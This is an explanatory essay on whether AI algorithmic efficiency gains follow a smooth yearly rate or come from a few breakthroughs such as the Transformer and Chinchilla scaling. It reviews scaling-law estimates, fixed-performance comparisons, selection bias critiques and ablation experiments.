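# Do conceptual breakthroughs in AI fit a smooth trend of algorithmic efficiency?

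## What is the yearly efficiency rate, and what is the objection to it?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of ability. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor. A factor of three means that, because methods have improved, reaching the same level takes a third of the computation it took a year earlier on the same chips. Estimates for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often near three, and many AI forecasts assume that a rate of about that size will continue for years.

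The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a forecast of this kind. Its user sets the growth of investment, the growth of computation per dollar, the rate of algorithmic progress and the amount of computation that a "transformative" AI would require. The model then gives, for each year, the probability that somebody trains such a system. Small differences in the algorithmic rate have a large effect because they compound. A factor of two a year becomes about 1,000 over a decade, and a factor of three becomes about 59,000.

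The objection to the yearly efficiency rate is that a few inventions, rather than a steady flow of better methods, changed what language models could do, and that nobody could have predicted their dates by extrapolating a trend. To examine this objection, we first need to define the rate more exactly.

### Compute, loss and effective compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training on a large amount of text to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates this at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Two are for running the model forward, and four are for the backward pass,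 which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a regular curve as training compute C grows, provided that the developer chooses the model's size well and has enough text:

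L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. A relation of this form is called a scaling law. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute if the curve held that far, which is not guaranteed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. It also notes that the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law holds locally rather than universally. According to the same work, a model with too few parameters for its data cannot absorb what the data contain, and a model with too many has not seen enough text to use them. Choosing the size well means staying near the boundary between the two, as compute-optimal training does.

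A scaling law can also convert a drop in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.84 with the same training compute. Under the formula above, the old method would have needed (3.00 / 2.84)^20, or about three, times as much compute to reach the same loss. Because the exponent is 20, this estimate is sensitive to small differences in loss. If the new loss had been 2.80, the old method would have needed about four times as much compute.

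Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this exchange into a general definition, the compute-equivalent gain. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one without the innovation and one with it, and the second performs better. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute at which the old method would have matched that better performance. The definition requires compute-optimal training throughout. In their toy example, the improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. Performance can be measured by loss or by a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A gain measured on a benchmark applies to that benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make the innovation as useful overall as five times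 the compute. The gain is also relative to a family of models, because someone has to specify the older method used for comparison, called the reference algorithm.

In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI plots capability against the logarithm of training compute and shows an innovation as a shift of the whole line to the left. Epoch AI adds that this picture is too simple, because the new line need not be parallel to the old one. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute. Epoch AI also prefers the term "software progress", because many estimates of the algorithmic rate include gains from better training data.

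Effective compute is the compute a developer actually has, multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined "scaling up" the models of 2012 to match the systems of 2018 using more compute, more parameters, more data and a little tuning, but no new ideas. Over those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency, on their measure, grew 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this part of their paper speculative.

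A single year shows the arithmetic. Let the compute in the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4 and let efficiency grow by a factor of 3:

4 × 3 = 12

log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 3 = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08

Effective compute has grown twelvefold, or by about 1.08 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters work in logarithms because they can then add instead of multiply, and a steady yearly rate becomes a straight line. Five years at this rate make 5 × 1.08 = 5.4 orders of magnitude, about a 250,000-fold increase. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an overview from an AI safety organisation, does the same calculation with guesses of 3.5 for compute and 4.5 for algorithms, which multiply to about 16 a year.

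In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) explicitly make the further assumption that the efficiency factor is the same every year. In their model, a given number of parameters and a given amount of text count for more each year, at a constant exponential rate. They estimate from the record that the required compute halves about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. The main version of their equations includes the year but has no term for the introduction of the Transformer.

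### The four innovations that critics name

Developers build a modern language model in two stages. In pre-training, traditionally by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict general text. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes how the model behaves. Of the four innovations that come up most often in this dispute, the first concerns the network's architecture and the other three concern post-training.

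Attention lets a network weigh each part of its input by its relevance to the current step. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used it so that a translation program no longer had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, a network that relied on attention alone. Unlike its predecessors, it did not process text word by word, so far more of the training could run in parallel. The Transformer came into wide use in 2018.

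Instruction tuning is further training on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* and applied it to a pre-trained model, using more than 60 existing datasets. They wanted the model to do kinds of task that weren't in that training, given only the instruction. The method became widely used in 2022.

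Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from people's judgements of which of several outputs is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The idea goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and early work applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 after first training the model on human demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). RLHF came into wide use with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

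Reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning trains a model to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, typically by having a program check the final answer and rewarding the chain if the answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 introduced the method to the public in late 2024, and leading developers were widely using it by 2025. The method also made test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, much more important.

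The items in this list are not fully separate. Ouyang and colleagues trained on both demonstrations and preferences in one procedure, so comparing their finished model with GPT-3 measures the combined effect.

### Three claims inside one objection

In its strongest form, the objection is that "three a year" makes a short list of historical accidents look like a regular trend. A forecaster sees that the same performance takes far less compute than it did a decade ago and divides the gain evenly among the years. On this view, though, the gain came in a few steps, and the most important of these made models useful for things that earlier models did not do at all, which a measure of the compute needed for the same performance cannot capture. The next step of this kind might come next year or in fifteen years, and might be small or enormous.

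There are three claims in that paragraph.

Concentration is the claim that a few steps supplied most of the gain. Six innovations worth a factor of 1.2 each multiply to about three, so a field could become three times more efficient in a year without any notable invention. On a logarithmic scale, a single innovation worth a factor of ten equals about thirteen of these small ones. Progress is lumpy when large steps make up most of the total on that scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends a version of this claim for the core learning algorithm, crediting most of the gain there to the Transformer and the correct choice of its settings.

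Incommensurability is the claim that the steps changed what systems do, not only how much compute they need to do it. If no amount of extra compute would have brought the old method to the new behaviour, then C′ in the definition above does not exist, and neither does the gain. A milder form of the claim is that C′ exists but differs so much from task to task that no single number can describe the gain. Multiplying across years is then also a mistake, since a threefold saving on translation in one year and a threefold saving on arithmetic in the next do not make a ninefold saving on either. Byrnes puts RLHF and reasoning training in a category of changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Hernandez and Brown, who helped to introduce the measure, similarly wrote that comparing a new system with a sufficiently old approach would sometimes yield only "an astronomical number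 that might not have much meaning".

Unforecastability is the claim that no one can predict when the next step will come or how large it will be. Because the claim is about the future, an accounting of past gains can't settle it alone. Redwood Research uses a yearly rate but grants much of the claim in a footnote, saying that algorithmic improvement has been somewhat discrete and that shifts larger than the recent ones are possible.

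Critics tend to run the three together. They are logically separate, as a few invented cases make clear.

If one innovation arrived exactly every five years and cut the compute needed for every task by a factor of 243, with no gains in between, progress would be extremely concentrated. Yet each innovation's effect could be measured exactly in compute, and everyone would know when to expect the next one. The average efficiency gain would be threefold a year (3^5 = 243), which would be correct over any five-year span but useless for a single year.

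A developer might add one modest ability each quarter according to a published plan: reading photographs, then hearing speech, then looking things up in a database. No addition is much larger than the others, and customers know what is coming. But a model that accepts only text cannot read a photograph however much compute goes into training it. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore undefined at every step, so only incommensurability holds in this case.

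In a third field, hundreds of researchers find small savings, and engineers measure how much compute each one saves, to the nearest percent. No one can predict which saving will come next, when it will come, or how large it will be, so the claim of unforecastability is fully true here, but the other two claims are false.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for another. Showing that the Transformer supplied most of the measured saving would not settle whether RLHF's benefit can be expressed as an amount of compute, or when the Transformer's successor will arrive. Two of the claims are also difficult to combine. "Most of the gain" requires a unit for adding up the gain, so a critic who insists that the great steps have no value in compute needs another measure of progress before saying what share they supplied.

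### The defence in brief

The case for the yearly rate begins with the third invented field. A forecaster needs only the combined gain from innovations to be regular. Efficiency growth over ten years is the product of all the gains made in those years, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A forecast of effective compute uses only that total, so it doesn't matter which laboratory finds which trick in which month, as long as the total over several years stays close to its trend. Redwood Research says this kind of averaging is the likely reason broad trends can persist while the underlying methods change.

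A defender of the rate can thus accept that nobody can predict the next invention without weakening the case for the rate. Concentration of progress in a few large steps is harder to answer, because a sum with three or four large terms may be much less regular than a sum of hundreds of small ones. How much less depends on how many large steps fall within the forecast period. The argument doesn't apply if innovations are incommensurable, because only quantities in a common unit can be added. A defender who concedes that the main innovations have no value in compute must look for the regularity in something else, such as benchmark scores.

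## How is the rate estimated, and could the method detect a sudden step?

The defence of the yearly rate depends on the combined gain from inventions staying close to a trend, but nobody observes that gain directly. Researchers infer it from models that other people trained for other purposes. Some fit a statistical model in which a language model's publication date is one of the variables. Others choose a level of ability and track the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. Anson Ho, who surveyed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, calls these approaches "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph". Either approach can produce a steady yearly factor even when the gains were uneven.

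### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues gathered results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. For 231 models they had everything they needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They started from a scaling law in which a model makes errors partly because it is finite and partly because it has seen a finite amount of text:

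L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants to be fitted. The original law also has a floor for the loss. Ho and colleagues left it out of most versions, because their data gave a poor estimate of it and it hardly affected the result. To bring in progress, they replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow with the year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

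D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates, a and b, add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The central estimates are about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b, which give a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or a little under nine months.

Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled versions of the data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute required, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When they pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the median was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or about 250-fold to 1.6-fold per year. Policy documents tend to use the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert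 assessment written for governments, gives a range of 2- to 6-fold per year and attributes it to a 2024 study.

Ho and colleagues assumed that N_eff and D_eff each grow at a constant rate, so their fit gives a smooth exponential whatever the history looked like. The data determine only how steep the curve is, and the result is therefore not evidence that growth was steady.

A good fit does not confirm the assumption either. The preferred equation explained about 91 percent of the variation in models that Ho and colleagues had held back from the fitting, but model size and the amount of training text can account for much of that. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the benefit of extra scale changes too, and these explained between 88 and 91 percent. If the data can barely distinguish a constant yearly saving from a changing scaling law, they are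 unlikely to distinguish it from a handful of steps.

### One step, fitted by a line

Suppose an analyst measures efficiency once a year for ten years. It stays at 1 for the first five years, then a discovery raises it to 64, where it stays for the other five. Counted in doublings, the measurements are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. The least-squares line through these points rises by 0.91 doublings a year, which is about 1.9-fold growth (2^0.91 ≈ 1.9). The analyst can report that efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year with an R² of about 0.76, meaning that the line accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation, even though a single discovery produced all of the growth.

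The line would mislead a forecaster. It gives an efficiency of nearly 6 in the fifth year, when the true figure is still 1, and 136 in the tenth year, when the true figure is 64. If there are no further discoveries, it gives about 3,200 in the fifteenth year, when the true figure is still 64.

The estimated rate also depends on how many years without progress the analyst includes. With twenty years of data, ten on each side of the same discovery, the rate falls to 1.4-fold a year while R² stays at 0.75. A high R² is therefore not evidence that progress was gradual.

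The step is obvious in a plot of those ten points, but it is much harder to see in real data, partly because the measurements are noisy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only about 10 percent. Over the same period, developers also changed how they evaluated their models, for example by giving them longer stretches of text to work from. A rough calculation in the same paper suggests that this change alone could have lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did.

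Slow adoption also makes a sudden step look gradual. Suppose another fifth of laboratories adopts the 64-fold discovery each year. Average efficiency, measured in doublings, then rises by 1.2 a year, or 2.3-fold, for five years, so a single invention produces an exact exponential. The data of Ho and colleagues contain a similar mixture, with 103 models that use the Transformer and 127 that do not.

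Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress. They added a variable that is 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones, which allowed the fit to have a different doubling time for each period. They repeated this for cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for the start of 2017. This is weak evidence that the Transformer, which appeared in the middle of that year, sped up progress, because there are few data from before 2017 and because one striking result among five cutoffs could be chance. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but they call their approach "statistically under-powered", so it could have missed weaker effects.

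Even with more data, the check could miss a sudden step, because it compares rates of growth and a step need not change the rate. In the ten-year example, efficiency is flat before and after the discovery. An analyst who fitted the two halves separately and compared their slopes would find no difference, although efficiency had risen 64-fold in between.

Epoch AI's own summary of the work lists as its first limitation that the model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. Experiments are better suited to that, and they can give a very different picture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older architecture to the Transformer.

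### The cheapest model at a fixed level

The other method makes no assumption about the shape of progress until someone fits a trend line to the results. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to pass that mark. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of transformative AI later drew on this rate.

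OpenAI, where both researchers worked, published the dates of the records behind this figure:

| Network | Date | Gain since AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

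The steps are plainly visible. There was no new record for 31 months after GoogLeNet, although a doubling of efficiency every 16 months would have cut the compute needed 3.8-fold in that time. Two records within eleven weeks then raised efficiency 4.9-fold, which brought it back above the trend. The trend line fits the seven years as a whole fairly well but predicts the change in any single year poorly. No single step dominates, since the largest, GoogLeNet's, supplied a little under 40 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

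Even this staircase is partly an artefact of measurement. Hernandez and Brown note that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's level of accuracy, so the date of a record depends on when somebody happened to publish a network that also reached that level with little compute. Small training choices also affect the measured gains. A smoother schedule for the size of the training adjustments often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training once it was within half a percent of its final accuracy, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

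The choice of level can change the answer even more. An early model can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. In computer vision, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that this choice can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues tried the method on language models as a check and got halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for three reference models. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the statistical approach in effect averages over such levels to get a single growth rate. This requires assuming a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

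Aaron Scher applied the graphical method to recent language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 was a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year, a halving time of 2.9 months. When he gave more weight to the lines he trusted more, the average was about 60-fold a year, a halving time of two months.

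Some of these lines are based on very few models, and at one score the estimated rate was about 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability by combining their results on many benchmarks, ran into an even stranger figure. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year. It is much more likely that the two companies had been working at different levels of efficiency all along. The graphical method can miss a real step between two records or produce a huge one that never happened.

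### Differences between laboratories

The statistical method has its own version of this problem, because the equations for N_eff and D_eff give every laboratory the same efficiency at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that, taken literally, this would rule out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. Whitfill argues that the assumption can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise, because developers learn from small experiments how good their methods are before they decide how much compute and text to use. The recorded scale may therefore be related to the unrecorded quality of a laboratory's methods.

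The equation has no term for differences in method between laboratories. If those with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text, and β comes out too high. That leaves too little of the improvement to attribute to the passing years, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with weaker methods instead use more text to compensate, extra text looks less valuable than it is, so β comes out too low and the estimated rate too high. Whitfill proves both results for a simplified case in which only the amount of text matters, and he finds either pattern plausible.

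One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so Whitfill estimates that the fit may have overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting the overall estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is equivalent to progress of about 1.1-fold a year. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason, suggested by Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents look alike.

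To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real publication years and dataset sizes, with the true gain in data efficiency set at 45 percent a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ. Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his survey for Epoch AI.

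That survey also shows how little the published estimates agree:

| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on test texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | combined benchmark score | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines on a graph | combined benchmark score | 10 | 2 to 400 |
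| MIRI | score on the Artificial Analysis index | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The estimates vary partly because the rows measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, whereas benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training. Across the pre-training estimates in his survey, Anson Ho finds error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. With updated data, the interval for the 2024 estimate alone widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. His own best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He still thinks a rate of several-fold a year is likely, partly because quite different approaches are all consistent with it and partly because individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far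 better on a broad test of knowledge, which he interprets as a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Even close agreement between estimates may do little to confirm them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that look like independent confirmation, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but argues that they measure quite different things. The 7.5-month figure, for example, comes from the prices users pay to run models.

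### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's analysis distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed for an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the appearance of abilities that no model had before, to the extent that they come from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up is comparatively easy to observe because it takes only a date, a score and a compute estimate for each model. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best model, and usually nobody has trained the old methods at that scale.

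Each line on a graph starts with the first model to reach the chosen level, so it measures only how much more efficiently later models reach that level and leaves out the invention that first made it possible. Hernandez and Brown start their count at AlexNet, so their estimate leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself made. They think the omission is large. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that made the breakthrough in that game, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. OpenAI writes on its page about the work that new capabilities generally account for more of the conceptual progress than efficiency gains of the kind it measured.

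The graphical method's most important limitation for the critic's argument is that an innovation that creates a capability cannot appear as a step in the line for that capability, because the line begins with it. The innovation can appear only in the lines for easier levels that older models had already reached, where its benefit may be much smaller if that benefit depends on scale.

The statistical model of Ho and colleagues assumes that efficiency improves by the same yearly factor for record-breaking models at the frontier and for small models catching up to them. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the researchers estimate that frontier models used about 10^25 FLOP at the time of writing. From 2014 to 2023, the fitted rate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but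 the researchers note that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT, using 3 percent of the compute it took to train BERT. This looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold because the estimate leaves out the compute spent on the larger model. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation does not let a developer already at the frontier reach higher capabilities with the same compute.

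So the published rates mainly measure catch-up, but forecasting when a more capable system will appear requires the rate at the frontier. If the catch-up rate is used to estimate the frontier rate, distillation biases the estimate upward and the lack of credit for reaching a capability first biases it downward, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The two kinds of progress can also have different consequences. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a collection of tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute yields on the tasks it can already do. In his model, AI research accelerates itself without extra compute or human researchers only if both improve fast enough, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. The estimates of fixed-task efficiency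 described here supply only the efficiency input, where he finds the widest gap between sources, an order of magnitude. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

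## How much of the measured gain came from a few innovations?

Experiments can separate the contributions of individual inventions, which a fitted yearly rate combines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (ICML 2026). Their results are the strongest experimental support so far for the claim that a few innovations produced most of the gain. The researchers also offer an explanation of how a single invention could produce a smooth trend for years.

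### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. They chose a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

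| Component | Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal numbers | before each block | after each block | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Way of marking each token's position | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each block | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Method of rescaling | RMSNorm | layer normalisation | 1.09 |
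| Schedule for the size of adjustments | cosine decay | other common schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes reached a factor of two, and their combined gain was smaller than the individual figures suggest. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with older choices for everything in the table except the adjustment rule. Based on the separate gains, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

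Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who tested old parts one at a time in a modern car would therefore overrate each modern part. On a logarithmic scale, the measured 7.9-fold gain is about a third less than the sum of the separate gains. Adding up published gains from many small inventions to explain a yearly rate may therefore overstate their combined effect.

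The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which would make the move from the LSTM to the retro Transformer worth only a factor of about 2.2 at this tiny scale. Either way, all the tested changes together come to less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates from the literature for better datasets, better tokenization, and other innovations that the team did not test raises the total to about 76. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

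### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with the size of the adjustments tuned separately for each architecture. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The researchers then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, after subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove:

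Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the removable part of the loss by 19 percent for the Transformer and by 14 percent for the LSTM, so the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolated to the compute levels typical of 2017, the factor is about 77.

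The changes made to the Transformer after 2017 had no comparable effect. The retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, so its curve runs almost parallel to the modern Transformer's, and the researchers treat the gain between the two as constant. If the small difference in exponents persisted over five orders of magnitude, though, it would multiply the gain by about 1.6.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent innovation, a correction to the balance between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculated rather than measured how much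 compute the older recommendation wastes, assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. These gains apply to a developer who had followed the older recommendation exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

The team combined these results and extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. The largest models that year used far more.

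| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2.6 in the third row is roughly the product of the measured 1.33 and a literature estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts. In this design, the network contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. The team left datasets and tokenisation out of this total because the estimates for them were too uncertain.

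For a developer of small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the whole set of innovations might have improved efficiency only 20-fold. By comparison, hardware improved about 32-fold in ten years if it followed Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years.

The older conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reported a 6,930-fold total gain, and an early summary by MIT FutureTech, the researchers' laboratory, attributed 91 percent of the gain at 2025 compute levels to the two large innovations. The total has since halved but the share has hardly changed, which suggests that the share is the more robust result.

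### One invention can produce a smooth exponential

Suppose an invention's gain over the older method is proportional to C^k, where C is training compute. If developers increase their compute by a factor of g every year, the gain grows by a factor of g^k every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Steady growth in compute then looks like a steady flow of new ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They take the growth in compute from the record of notable models, which is 4.1-fold a year. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year. The value of k follows:

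4.1^k = 1.63

k = ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35

The gain is therefore proportional to compute to the power of about 0.35. As a rough check, setting the losses in the two scaling laws above equal gives an exponent of 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093) for the LSTM's compute, or 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1) for the Transformer's. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain then grows by 48 or 73 percent a year, compared with 63 percent in the example.

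Growth of 63 percent a year multiplies the gain by 19 over six years, so an advantage of 77 in 2017 would become one of about 1,400 in 2023. An analyst plotting the logarithm of efficiency against the date would see a straight line, and might conclude that researchers had been making discoveries at a constant rate. On a logarithmic scale, 63 percent a year is a little under half of the 2.83-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues quote from the earlier statistical work, so one invention from 2017, together with growing budgets, could account for that much of the trend.

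The growth is real for anyone who compares new models with LSTMs, and it will continue as long as budgets keep growing and the two scaling laws hold, but the trend is misleading about its cause. A line fitted through a single sudden step, by contrast, misdescribes the data itself.

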